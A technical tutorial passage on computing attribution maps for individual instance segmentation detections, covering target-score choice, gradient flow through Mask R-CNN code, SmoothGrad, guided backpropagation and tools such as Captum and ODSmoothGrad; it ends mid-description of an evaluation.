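# Explaining instance segmentation detections with Jacobian saliency, integrated gradients and LIME

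## What an instance segmentation model outputs and what an attribution map is

An instance segmentation model finds each object in an image that belongs to a class it was trained to recognize, labels it, and marks its pixels. Typical uses are medical imaging and autonomous driving, where an object's exact shape matters as well as its position. The models are neural networks, often with tens of millions of parameters, and their output doesn't explain why they detected a particular object. Attribution methods try to provide part of that explanation by assigning each pixel or region of the image a number for its influence on the output. Jacobian saliency, integrated gradients and LIME are three such methods, all first developed for simpler models that produce one set of class scores for a whole input.

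Object detection usually means drawing a rectangle around each object. Semantic segmentation labels each pixel but doesn't separate objects, so two overlapping cars merge into a single area labelled "car". According to Ultralytics, the company behind the widely used YOLO family of fast detectors, an instance segmentation model returns two masks, two boxes and two confidence scores for two cars, while a semantic segmentation model returns one class map with no per-object scores. (Panoptic segmentation combines the semantic and instance versions, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains.) These differences matter for explanation because most published attribution work on models beyond classifiers concerns either semantic segmentation models, which have no score for "this car" that a method could explain, or box detectors, which have no masks.

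### One image through Mask R-CNN

Mask R-CNN is the easiest model to learn the steps from because each step is a separate component. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) extended an existing box detector, Faster R-CNN, with a branch that outputs masks. Suppose the input is a photograph of a skier on a slope.

The image first goes through the backbone, a convolutional network with 50 or 101 layers in the original experiments. The backbone turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid with one cell for about every 16 pixels in each direction. Each cell holds a list of numbers describing the image around that spot. Because the backbone stacks dozens of layers, the numbers in one cell depend on a patch of the image far wider than 16 pixels.

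A small network, the region proposal network, then processes this grid. It starts from reference boxes in five scales and three aspect ratios, estimates whether each box contains an object of any kind, and adjusts the box's edges. The best 300 or 1,000 boxes, depending on the backbone, become proposals. Several will cover the skis, several the skier, and many only background.

Proposals vary in size, but the next layers need a fixed-size input, so the model samples a small grid of features (7 × 7, say) from each proposal. Faster R-CNN did this with rounding. A box edge at pixel 100 falls at 100/16 = 6.25 on the feature map, and rounding moves it to 6, which is pixel 96. This four-pixel shift hardly affects the class label, but it makes the mask inaccurate. Mask R-CNN (He et al.) replaced the rounding with RoIAlign, which keeps the 6.25 and interpolates between the neighbouring cells. This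 change alone improved mask accuracy by a relative 10% to 50%.

Three small output networks, called heads, use the sampled features. The class head gives a score for every class, and the box head gives a correction to the box. The mask head gives one small mask for each class, and every pixel of a mask holds a logit, a raw output that can be any real number. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) turns each mask logit a into a probability, so a logit of 0 corresponds to 0.5. It is applied to each mask separately, so a high probability for one class does not lower the probability for another. The class head alone determines the object's class, and the model uses only the mask for that class. He and colleagues found that separating classification from mask prediction was essential for accuracy. Because the label "skis" and the outline of the skis come from different heads, they could depend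 on different pixels.

At this point the model has hundreds of scored boxes, many of them near-copies of each other. A confidence threshold removes the low-scoring ones. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates: it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, moves on to the best box that remains, and repeats. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

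IoU(A, B) = area of A ∩ B / area of A ∪ B

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If one of two identical boxes is shifted sideways by half its width, half of each box still overlaps the other, but the IoU is only 1/3. The same formula works for masks.

The three heads run in parallel during training. At inference, Mask R-CNN saves time by running the mask head last, and only on the 100 highest-scoring remaining boxes. It resizes each chosen mask to fit its box, then applies a probability threshold of 0.5 to mark each pixel as part of the object or not.

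The result is a list of detections. Each detection is one object the model reports, with its class, confidence score, box and, in instance segmentation, pixel mask. The clean-up steps either keep a detection or discard it, which is awkward for any explanation method that alters the image. A slight change can lower the skis' score below the threshold, or cause an overlapping box to replace theirs in the list.

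### Newer designs, and the models in use in 2026

One-stage models skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly at every position of the feature maps. YOLO26, the current YOLO model, is one-stage. It outputs a stack of prototype maps P₁, P₂, … once per image and a short list of coefficients for each detection (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). The mask logits of detection i are the weighted sum Σₖ cᵢₖPₖ. Query-based models start from a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, each of which gathers information from across the image and returns one object or nothing. These models need no non-maximum suppression because training pairs every real object with exactly one query. In *RF-DETR* (2025), Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues obtain each mask from the dot product of a query's vector with a vector for every pixel, which they note is close to the prototype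 idea. The two designs have been converging in other ways too. YOLO26's default head also needs no non-maximum suppression and returns at most 300 detections.

Vendors' own pages are the most direct guide to which models people use, though vendors recommend what they sell. Ultralytics advises starting new projects with YOLO26, whose successor has no launch date yet, and using Meta's SAM 3 for segmentation from prompts. Roboflow's *instance segmentation* page lists its own RF-DETR-Seg, the YOLO segmentation models and descendants of Mask R-CNN for production work, and the SAM family for labelling and editing. RF-DETR-Seg has been available in a full range of sizes since January 2026 (Skalski, *New RF-DETR Segmentation Checkpoints from Nano to 2XLarge*). Researchers also use it as a baseline. *GTR* (2026) compares its own real-time model with RF-DETR-Seg and the ECInsSeg family, and reports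 that its model is the most accurate in every size group.

Mask R-CNN is much less accurate than these models. The standard measure is mask AP on COCO, a benchmark with 80 everyday classes. Mask AP counts a mask as correct if its IoU with the annotated mask passes a threshold, and averages over several thresholds. The best Mask R-CNN of 2017 scored 37.1, the largest YOLO26 scores 47.0 and the largest RF-DETR-Seg scores 49.9. The 2017 figure comes from a different split of the data, so the gap is approximate. Mask R-CNN's age matters less for attribution than one might expect, since all of these models produce the same kinds of output. They differ in how they compute the score from the pixels and in whether they use a suppression step.

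### What the mask leaves open

When a model detects skis, the mask is a second prediction about the same object and gives its location. The mask does not explain the detection, because it does not show which pixels led the model to detect skis.

Mask R-CNN learns by reducing the sum of three errors, for the class, the box and the mask. Each error measures how far an output is from its annotation, not which pixels the network relied on. Training would therefore not penalize a network that recognized skis entirely from the snow and the skier's posture, provided it still drew the outline correctly. The architecture does not rule this out either, because the features inside a proposal already carry information from outside it.

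There is evidence that this happens. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) introduced D-RISE, a method that explains a box detector by running it on many randomly masked copies of the image. In its examples, detectors relied on ski poles, which were outside the box, to predict skis, and on the Apple logo, a small part of the object, to predict a laptop. Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*, describe a similar case from semantic segmentation, where a network labelled the sky mainly because of the trees next to it. These are single examples that depend on the attribution methods used, so they show that such reliance occurs but give little indication of how often. None of them involves instance segmentation, but Mask R-CNN shares nearly everything except its mask head with a box detector,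 so it would be surprising if adding that head removed the reliance.

SAM 3 is designed to use an object's surroundings when scoring it. The model takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and finds every match. The final score of each candidate object is its own score multiplied by a presence score, which is the model's estimate that the concept occurs anywhere in the image. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) separates recognition from localization because recognizing an object benefits from context across the whole image, while locating it is a local task. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that a low presence score can block every detection at once. A SAM 3 mask alone therefore cannot explain its confidence score, because the presence score depends on the whole image.

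Context can be useful evidence, as ski poles are for skis. But a detector that relies on the poles may miss a pair of skis propped against a wall without them, and its boxes and masks on ordinary ski photographs would not reveal this weakness.

### Attribution maps and three different questions

An attribution map is an image-sized array that gives each pixel or region a number for its influence on one chosen output of the model. It is also commonly called a saliency map or heatmap. The chosen output, called the target score, must be a single number computed from one detection. The confidence score is the obvious candidate, but there are others, and the choice affects the map.

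Two of the three methods use the gradient. For a function with many inputs and one output number, the gradient is the list of partial derivatives, one per input. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. A model with many output numbers has a Jacobian, a table with one row per output number and one column per input value. The entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, so each row is the gradient of one output.

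For a detector, the full table is very large. A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 input values. YOLO26 can return 300 detections, each with four box coordinates and a score (plus a class label, which is an integer and has no useful derivative). That makes 1,500 rows and about 1.8 billion entries, not counting mask pixels. Explaining one target score with its gradient requires only one row, which the network can compute in one backward pass, the same operation that training uses.

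Jacobian saliency displays this row as an image, usually showing only the size of each derivative. Each derivative measures how a tiny change to one pixel would affect the target score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made such maps for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and described the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most.

Integrated gradients explains how the score changes between a baseline and the real image. The baseline is a reference image that stands for the absence of information, such as a black one. The method adds up the score's gradients along a path of blends from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies by the difference in pixel values between the two. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as each input's contribution relative to such a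 baseline. By that definition, a bare gradient is not quite an attribution, because it measures sensitivity at one point without comparing the image to a baseline.

LIME measures how hiding parts of an image changes the target score, using only the segmentation model's inputs and outputs, not its gradients or other internals. It divides the image into superpixels, which are small connected regions of similar pixels, hides random sets of them, and records the score each time. It then fits a linear model whose coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to explain individual predictions of any classifier.

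The three methods can give very different answers for the same model and detection. Suppose the model detects a pair of skis with a confidence of 0.99, and either ski alone would be enough to keep it there. Tiny changes to either ski barely affect the score, so the gradient is close to zero on both. Hiding one ski also has almost no effect, but hiding both makes the score collapse. LIME's random samples include some where both are hidden, so its linear model attributes part of the score to each ski. Integrated gradients starts from a black image, where the score is near zero, and divides the whole rise to 0.99 among the pixels that contributed to it. The faint gradient therefore doesn't mean that the skis were irrelevant to the detection.

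## Choosing the number to explain for one detection

An image classifier outputs a fixed list of scores, one for each class, and an attribution method can explain the highest. A detector's list of detections varies in length from image to image, and each detection has several outputs, so the user first has to choose which score to explain. As *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* describes, altering the image produces a new list of detections, so methods that do this also need a rule for where in the new list to measure the change.

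### The main target scores

In the formulas below, z is the logit of the detection's class, aᵤᵥ is its mask logit at pixel (u, v), and σ is the sigmoid function. B₀ and M₀ are the box and the set of mask pixels that the model predicted for the original image. R is a region of N pixels that the user fixes in advance.

| Target score | Formula | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class logit | T = z | What counts for or against this class in this box? |
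| Box coordinate | T = x₁, y₁, x₂ or y₂ | What puts the left, top, right or bottom edge where it is? |
| Sum of mask logits | T = Σ aᵤᵥ over M₀ | What supports the mask over the pixels it originally covered? |
| Mean mask probability | T = (1/N) Σ σ(aᵤᵥ) over R | How much of this region does the model still assign to the object? |
| Combined score | T = maxⱼ IoU(B₀, Bⱼ) · Oⱼ · pⱼ | Does the output still contain a detection like the original? |

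In the combined score, j runs over all candidates in the output, and pⱼ is candidate j's probability for the original class. Oⱼ is a separate confidence that the candidate's box contains any object. Some detectors don't produce this confidence, in which case the factor drops out. D-RISE uses a similarity measure of this general form.

The class logit and the coordinates can depend on different pixels. In *DExT*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) made five maps per detection for three box detectors, one for the class logit and one for each coordinate. These detectors output shifts of a reference box's centre and changes to its width and height, so the left edge depends on two outputs. *DExT* converts these outputs to image coordinates before computing the gradient, so each coordinate map corresponds to one edge. A positive attribution for x₁ means that a region moves the left edge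 to the right and narrows the box, while a positive attribution for x₂ means that it widens the box.

For masks, the main decision is which pixels to include. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020) proposed summing the logits over a chosen set, which can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. It did this for Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients to make a coarse heatmap. Researchers working on semantic segmentation still disagree about the set:

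- *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) sums only over the predicted polyp.
- *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) averages over the entire output, on the grounds that this retains the most information.
- *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* (2026), on brain tumours, also sums the whole logit map of the class.

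The difference is large for a small object. If the output has 10,000 pixels and the object covers 500 of them, 95% of the terms in the average come from the background. The resulting map may mostly show why the model excluded the background from the object, which is reasonable to ask but rarely what the user wants to know.

M₀ should also stay fixed when the image changes. Suppose a mask covers 1,000 pixels, each with a logit of 4, and hiding some region lowers half of them to −4. Over the fixed set, the sum falls from 4,000 to 0. If the code recomputes the mask each time, the lost pixels drop out of the sum, and the score falls only to 2,000. The mean probability over the fixed pixels falls from 0.98 to 0.50, which is easier to interpret because it shows that the model has lost half the object. *Seg-XRes-CAM*, by Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, used a related score to explain regions of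 semantic segmentations by random masking. It compared the region's prediction before and after masking using the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. This score doesn't need access to logits, but it has no useful gradient on thresholded masks.

The combined score is the closest to what a user of the detector would notice, and the hardest to interpret. Take a detection with a class probability of 0.9 and no separate object confidence. Its score falls to 0.30 if the box slides sideways by half its width, which makes the IoU 1/3, or if the box stays put and the class probability drops to 0.30. An attribution map of the combined score doesn't show whether a region determines the position or the class, so separate maps are better when that distinction matters.

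### Logits or probabilities

Each class score and mask pixel is available as a logit or as a probability. For a sigmoid score s = σ(a), the chain rule gives

∂s/∂x = s(1 − s) · ∂a/∂x

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 at s = 0.5, 0.09 at s = 0.9 and 0.0099 at s = 0.99. For a detection with s = 0.99, the gradient of the probability is therefore about a hundredth of the gradient of the logit.

For Jacobian saliency of a single sigmoid score p, the sigmoid's derivative, p(1 − p), multiplies the gradient at every image pixel by the same factor. This makes the map fainter without changing its pattern, and the usual rescaling for display removes the difference unless the numbers become too small for the computer's precision. The pattern does change when the target score averages many mask probabilities, because each mask pixel is weighted by its own derivative. A mask pixel at 0.99 has a weight of 0.0099,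 while an uncertain one at 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, about 25 times as much. Uncertain pixels tend to lie along the outline, so the gradient of the mean mask probability mostly explains the outline, while the gradient of the summed logits gives interior pixels the same weight as those on the outline.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many blended images, and s(1 − s) differs between them, so its pattern can change too. LIME doesn't use gradients, but the sigmoid's flattening also affects it. If hiding a region lowers a logit from 8 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9933, so the region looks almost irrelevant.

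Many class heads, including that of Mask R-CNN, use a softmax instead, which makes the probabilities of all classes sum to 1. The gradient of the chosen class's probability p is then

∇p = p · Σₖ pₖ(∇z − ∇zₖ), summed over the other classes k

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the matching result for Grad-CAM heatmaps. The formula shows that a logit map highlights what supports a class, while a probability map highlights what supports that class over the alternatives. Suppose a model gives skis a probability of 0.99 and snowboard 0.01. The gradient of the skis probability is 0.0099 times the difference between the skis logit gradient and the snowboard logit gradient. Snow that raises both logits equally therefore cancels out of the probability map but remains in the skis logit map.

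A valid argument against using softmax logits is that adding the same number t to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training on the probabilities doesn't constrain t. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering a classifier so that t depends on one corner of a late layer. The altered network's probabilities were identical to the original's, but its logit-based Grad-CAM heatmaps were badly distorted. This deliberate attack doesn't show that ordinary networks have logits with a large common part. Sigmoid logits don't have this problem, because adding t to one changes its probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues more generally for probabilities because training compares them, not the logits, with the labels.

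The experimental evidence is mixed and comes from classifiers. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods like integrated gradients did better on logits and methods related to Grad-CAM did better on probabilities, while results for plain gradients fluctuated. The logit is therefore a sensible default for integrated gradients, but for Jacobian saliency the choice should depend on the question being asked. For a softmax head, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) is a possible compromise. It doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit, it keeps rising when p is close to 1, and for a sigmoid score it equals the logit.

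### Where the gradient stops

A two-stage detector has several steps that the software doesn't differentiate, so a gradient can't account for them. The code of torchvision, PyTorch's computer vision library, shows where these steps are. The Linux distribution Debian publishes a copy of version 0.21.

The code calls `detach` on the region proposal network's object scores and box corrections, which keeps their values but makes PyTorch treat them as constants from there on. The programmers' comment reads "do not backprop through objectness". The code then takes the highest-scoring boxes, drops the tiny and low-scoring ones, applies non-maximum suppression and keeps a limited number as proposals.

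The heads' code, in Debian's *roi_heads.py*, turns the class logits into softmax probabilities and then runs the clean-up steps, applying non-maximum suppression separately within each class. According to PyTorch's documentation, the suppression function returns only the surviving boxes' positions in the list, as integers. These integers have no derivative, but the surviving scores do because the code copies them unchanged from the earlier list. A user can therefore compute the gradient of a final confidence score without raising an error, and will get the gradient of the head's output with the selection held fixed.

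The code returns only probabilities for masks, so anyone who wants mask logits has to read them from inside the model. It also rounds the box to whole pixels when it pastes the mask into the image.

Detectron2, Facebook's detection library, follows the same design. Its training code, in *Source code for detectron2.modeling.roi_heads.fast_rcnn*, halts with the message "Proposals should not require gradients!" if they do.

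Thresholds, suppression and top-k selection are piecewise constant, so a small enough change to the image leaves the selection as it is, except exactly at a tipping point. Ignoring these steps gives the correct derivative for tiny changes but misses the jumps that larger changes cause. Detaching the proposal coordinates, however, discards a nonzero derivative, because a slight change to a pixel slightly moves the proposal, which changes the features that the heads sample from it. Jacobian saliency on an unmodified Mask R-CNN therefore computes the derivative of the score with respect to the image with the proposal held fixed, rather than the full derivative.

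The same applies to box coordinates. If a proposal's left edge is at pixel 100 and the box head moves it to 96, the gradient of x₁ shows what influenced the correction of −4, but not why the proposal started at 100. Both libraries also clip boxes to the image, so when the model predicts an edge beyond the border, the clipped coordinate is constant and its map is blank.

Pixels outside the box can still receive a gradient through the features inside it, but the gradient omits their influence on where the proposal is and whether it exists. Suppose a ski pole affects the result only by helping the region proposal network find the skis. The gradient of the class logit would be zero at the pole, yet hiding the pole could remove the detection, so LIME would give it a large coefficient. Both maps would be correct because they measure different effects.

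### Following one detection through altered images

Jacobian saliency needs only the original image, so it doesn't have to match detections between images. Integrated gradients and LIME run the model on many altered images, and in each output they have to find the score that corresponds to the original detection. There are three common ways to find this score.

To freeze the proposals, the user runs the region proposal network once, saves the boxes, and passes them to the heads for every altered image. This takes little new code in torchvision, where the heads accept features and proposals as separate inputs. Row 17 of the output then always refers to the same box, and the score changes continuously with the image. For a mask target, the user must also fix the final box and class, since the mask head depends on both. With frozen proposals, the map explains only what makes the heads classify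 the given box as "skis". It will miss the ski pole in the example above, because a frozen proposal can't vanish when the image changes.

**Reading the head's output before suppression.** Even a candidate that the threshold would remove has a class logit. Padmanabhan and colleagues relied on this to make maps for a detector early in its training, when it produced no final detections. They used the output box that later became the detection of interest. Gradient methods therefore have a starting point for explaining a missed object if the user can read the raw outputs, which qualifies the claim in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that they have none. Detectron2's inference function makes the lookup easy by returning the position of each surviving detection in the raw list. That position means the same thing for every image in a one-stage detector with fixed reference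 boxes. In a two-stage detector, an altered image yields a new set of proposals in a new order, so this remedy only works together with freezing.

In *ODSmoothGrad*, Gwon and Howell (2023) tried starting the gradient both before and after the clean-up steps. They first used the raw logits of RetinaNet, a one-stage box detector, but found the code hard to adapt to other models. They then started from Detectron2's final outputs, averaging over noisy copies of the image and aligning the boxes by IoU. The second set of maps was clearer, but the first had no averaging, so the comparison doesn't show which starting point is better.

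**Matching by IoU.** For each altered image, the user finds the detection of the same class that overlaps the original box most and records its score, or zero if none overlaps enough. This method needs no access to the model's internals and captures any change to the detection, including its disappearance. However, it can match the wrong object. When two skiers stand close together and the alteration hides one, the best remaining match may be the other, so the recorded score stays high. A strict IoU threshold prevents some of these errors but also gives zero to a detection whose box has only shifted. D-RISE takes the most similar candidate without a threshold, so a poor match lowers the score gradually.

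Newer designs reduce the problem but do not remove it. In a query-based model, the same query may return a different object when the image changes, so a query's number does not reliably identify an object.

Integrated gradients works best with a frozen proposal or a fixed raw output, because its path starts at an image with little or no content, where the final list of detections is often empty and there is nothing to match. LIME works best with matching, which needs no access to the model's internals. If a two-stage model's internals are available, running LIME with and without frozen proposals would separate the regions that support the class from those that only help locate the object.

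### A failed run, and a wrapper for one instance

Lightrun's *Erroneous unused differentiated Tensor when modifying return of detectron2 Faster RCNN* reproduces a bug report about Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods. A user changed Detectron2's Faster R-CNN to return a row of class probabilities for every candidate, summed the rows, and tried to compute integrated gradients with Captum. PyTorch raised an error that an input "appears to not have been used in the graph", meaning it found no differentiable path from the score to the image.

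In March 2022 a Captum maintainer traced the break to the image preprocessing. Gradients with respect to the backbone's input worked, so the code before the backbone was probably copying the image into a new array and losing the connection. The user then found a line that was likely responsible. The maintainer also noticed a second fault, which would have remained after the first was fixed. Integrated gradients feeds the model a batch of scaled copies of the image, 50 by default, and the scaling didn't seem to reach the later layers. The maintainer suggested using simple saliency or hiding regions instead. The user asked whether the model had to keep the 50 sets of predictions separate, as a 50 × 1,000 × 81 array, rather than merge them into 50,000 × 81. Integrated gradients does require separate sets, because each copy needs its own score.

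Fixing both faults would still not have explained one detection, because summing the rows adds up a class's probability over every candidate in the image, including near-duplicates and other objects. The maintainer's test code also sums over all detections, and it sums box coordinates instead of the scores described in its comment. The code ran without an error, but that does not guarantee that the target score is meaningful.

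That comment refers to Captum's tutorial on semantic segmentation, whose wrapper is the usual starting point for this kind of code. The wrapper turns the model's output into one number per class:

T(x) = Σ yᵤᵥ(x), summed over the pixels whose top class in the original image was the chosen one

Here yᵤᵥ is the chosen class's logit at pixel (u, v). According to the tutorial, summing the whole channel could mislead, because a pixel can have a high score for "bus" and still belong to another class. The tutorial takes the set of pixels from the original image because hiding parts of the image can change which class scores highest at a pixel. In its example, hiding the people or the background lowered the score for "bus", and hiding the bicycle appeared to have no effect.

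If the image contained two buses, this score would explain both together. Restricting the sum to the pixels of the left-hand bus only partly fixes this. The logits still come from a model that does not separate one bus from another, so the map shows why those pixels were classified as "bus", but not why they belong to this bus. The attribution method can also blur the distinction between the two buses. Hasany and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, and in their examples its maps barely indicated which region they were meant to explain.

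With an instance segmentation model, the wrapper needs the detection's own mask logits:

T(x) = Σ aᵤᵥ(x; B₀, c₀), summed over M₀

B₀ and c₀ are the original box and class, and M₀ comes from the instance's mask instead of the class map. In Mask R-CNN, this means running the mask head on the saved box, selecting the channel for c₀ and summing on the head's small grid, before the sigmoid and pasting. In a YOLO model, the wrapper must take the detection's coefficients from the same raw output position each time and let the gradient pass through both the coefficients and the prototype maps, because a pixel can alter the mask through either.

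## Jacobian saliency: the gradient of a detection with respect to the pixels

Once the user has chosen a target score T for one detection, a Jacobian saliency map takes one forward pass and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the image x, keeping track of gradients for the pixels, and find the detection.
2. Read out T, for example the detection's class logit.
3. Backpropagate from T to the image. This gives one row of the Jacobian, with a derivative for every colour channel of every pixel.
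4. Reduce the three colour derivatives of each pixel to one number.
5. Rescale the numbers for display.

For step 4, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, M = max(|∂T/∂r|, |∂T/∂g|, |∂T/∂b|), where r, g and b are the pixel's red, green and blue values. A pixel with derivatives of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) adds the absolute values instead, which gives 0.08.

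Step 5 matters because a few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that maps can come out almost entirely black unless these outliers are capped, for example at the 99th percentile. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged their published maps over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, so a map from a single raw gradient will often look rougher than theirs.

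### Sensitivity is not contribution

The justification for the map is a first-order Taylor approximation. If g is the gradient of T at the image x, and d is a small change to the image, then

T(x + d) ≈ T(x) + Σᵢ gᵢdᵢ

The formula is exact for a linear model, where the gradient is the list of weights. A neural network is only approximately linear near the image, so gᵢ predicts the effect of a slight change to pixel i. Removing the pixel is a larger change, and the formula may predict its effect badly.

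Even in a linear model, an input's gradient differs from its contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributed $105,000 of the capital and the second only $10,000. The rankings by gradient and by contribution are both correct. For a detection, the gradient shows which pixels to alter slightly to change the score, which is useful for constructing adversarial images, but someone who asks why the model detected skis usually wants to know how much each pixel contributed.

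The approximation can also fail very close to the image. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added noise too faint for a person to see to a photograph and tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, even though the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout.

### Signs, and pixels outside the box

A positive derivative means that increasing the pixel's value raises T, not that the pixel supports the detection. Brightening dark skis on snow may lower their score, which gives the ski pixels negative derivatives even though the model relies on them. With white skis on dark ground, the signs could reverse. This may be why Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values on ordinary photographs, while signs were informative for handwritten digits that are always white. But absolute values hide negative evidence, as Ancona and colleagues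 point out. A map of absolute values can't show whether a snowboard lying next to the skis raises or lowers the skis' score.

Pixels outside the detection's box often have nonzero derivatives too, because the features inside the box depend on a wider part of the image. R-CNN, the ancestor of Faster R-CNN, cropped about 2,000 regions and ran the network on each crop separately, so pixels outside a crop could not affect its detection (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025, *Explaining What Machines See*). In its successors, each 3 × 3 convolution on a grid with 16-pixel spacing widens the patch that a cell depends on by 32 pixels. Five such layers add 160 pixels, so a cell at the edge of the skis' box depends on pixels at least 80 pixels outside the box.

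Bright pixels outside the box are therefore normal, and they are weak evidence that the model relies on context. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a photograph that a classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly to 0.9966, and the gradient of the altered image still lay mostly outside the camera. This is a single image, but the check is easy to repeat. If a map highlights the ski poles, hiding them and running the detector again tests whether it needs them.

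Gradients tend to fall near the object. Simonyan and colleagues used a classifier's maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, without training on any bounding boxes. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did train for localization. To outline an object, they learned its colours from the brightest pixels in the map and then segmented the image by colour, rather than simply thresholding the map, because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

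### Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Three common variants start from the same backward pass. In the formulas, gᵢ(x) is the derivative of T with respect to input value i, and each εₖ is an image of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

| Variant | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | gᵢ(x) |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · gᵢ(x) |
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ), over n noisy copies |
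| Guided backpropagation | As the plain gradient, but each ReLU blocks negative derivatives |

**Gradient times input** is a rough estimate of contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as the first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the investment example it gives exactly $105,000 and $10,000. In an image, though, a pixel with a value of zero always gets zero attribution. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognizes the ball. Many models first subtract an average colour from the image, in which case greyish objects disappear from the map instead. Multiplying by the input also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes it look sharper without necessarily making it more accurate.

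**SmoothGrad** averages the score's gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Differentiation and averaging can be done in either order, so the result approximates the gradient of a smoothed score, the average of T over the noisy copies. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

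The added noise can push pixels beyond the range of real images. Snow is nearly white, so about half of the noise values would make it brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that such samples cause up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps.

**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass at ReLUs, which are units that output max(y, 0) for an input y. Let R be the derivative that arrives at a ReLU's output. Plain backpropagation passes R on if y > 0 and otherwise passes on zero. Guided backpropagation also requires R > 0. With y = 3 and R = −2, plain backpropagation passes on −2 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), who proposed the method in *Striving for Simplicity*, call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient, not a true one. Since the rule applies only at ReLUs, guided backpropagation returns the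 plain gradient in a network without them. Many newer detectors use smooth activations such as SiLU or GELU, so a tool that modifies only ReLUs may change little or nothing in them.

Guided backpropagation makes the cleanest maps of the three but is the least trustworthy. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images and found that the plain gradient changed much more between classes than the guided map did. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the classifier labelled it a "busby". The plain gradient map changed markedly, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

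Their explanation starts from a network with random filters. The filters that respond positively to an image patch resemble that patch on average. In the plain gradient, later layers multiply these filters by weights of both signs, so they largely cancel. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the filters add up to an approximate copy of the patch. Training changes which patches appear in the map, mostly favouring those with edges, but the map remains a partial copy of the image and hardly depends on the class.

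These experiments used classifiers. On a detector, the backward pass would start from the features of one box, so a guided map would probably show a crisp outline of the right object. A user could mistake this outline for evidence about the class, when it mainly reflects the object's edges.

### ODSmoothGrad: five maps for each detection

Gwon and Howell applied SmoothGrad to two box detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Like *DExT*, their ODSmoothGrad tool makes five maps for each detection, one for the class and one for each edge of the box. In a photograph of two Labradors, ODSmoothGrad made separate maps for each dog, while a classifier's Grad-CAM heatmap covered the "Labrador retriever" class as a whole.

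The tool runs the detector on 20 noisy copies of the image with σ = 0.05. If σ is a fraction of the pixel range, this is at most half the noise that Smilkov and colleagues recommended. The tool matches detections between runs if their boxes have an IoU above 0.7, then averages their saliency maps. The average leaves out runs in which the detection disappears, because they produce no map for it.

Gwon and Howell also describe taking absolute values before averaging, which differs slightly from the original SmoothGrad formula. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the original formula gives 0 and theirs gives 1. Fluctuations that would otherwise cancel therefore remain in the map.

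Their test asks whether the map for an edge lies near that edge. They took detections with confidence above 0.9 from a random set of COCO classes, blurred each map, and kept the pixels above 0.32 of the maximum as a region S. They then divided the annotated outline of the object into thirds, horizontally and vertically, and measured

overlap = area of (S ∩ third) / area of S

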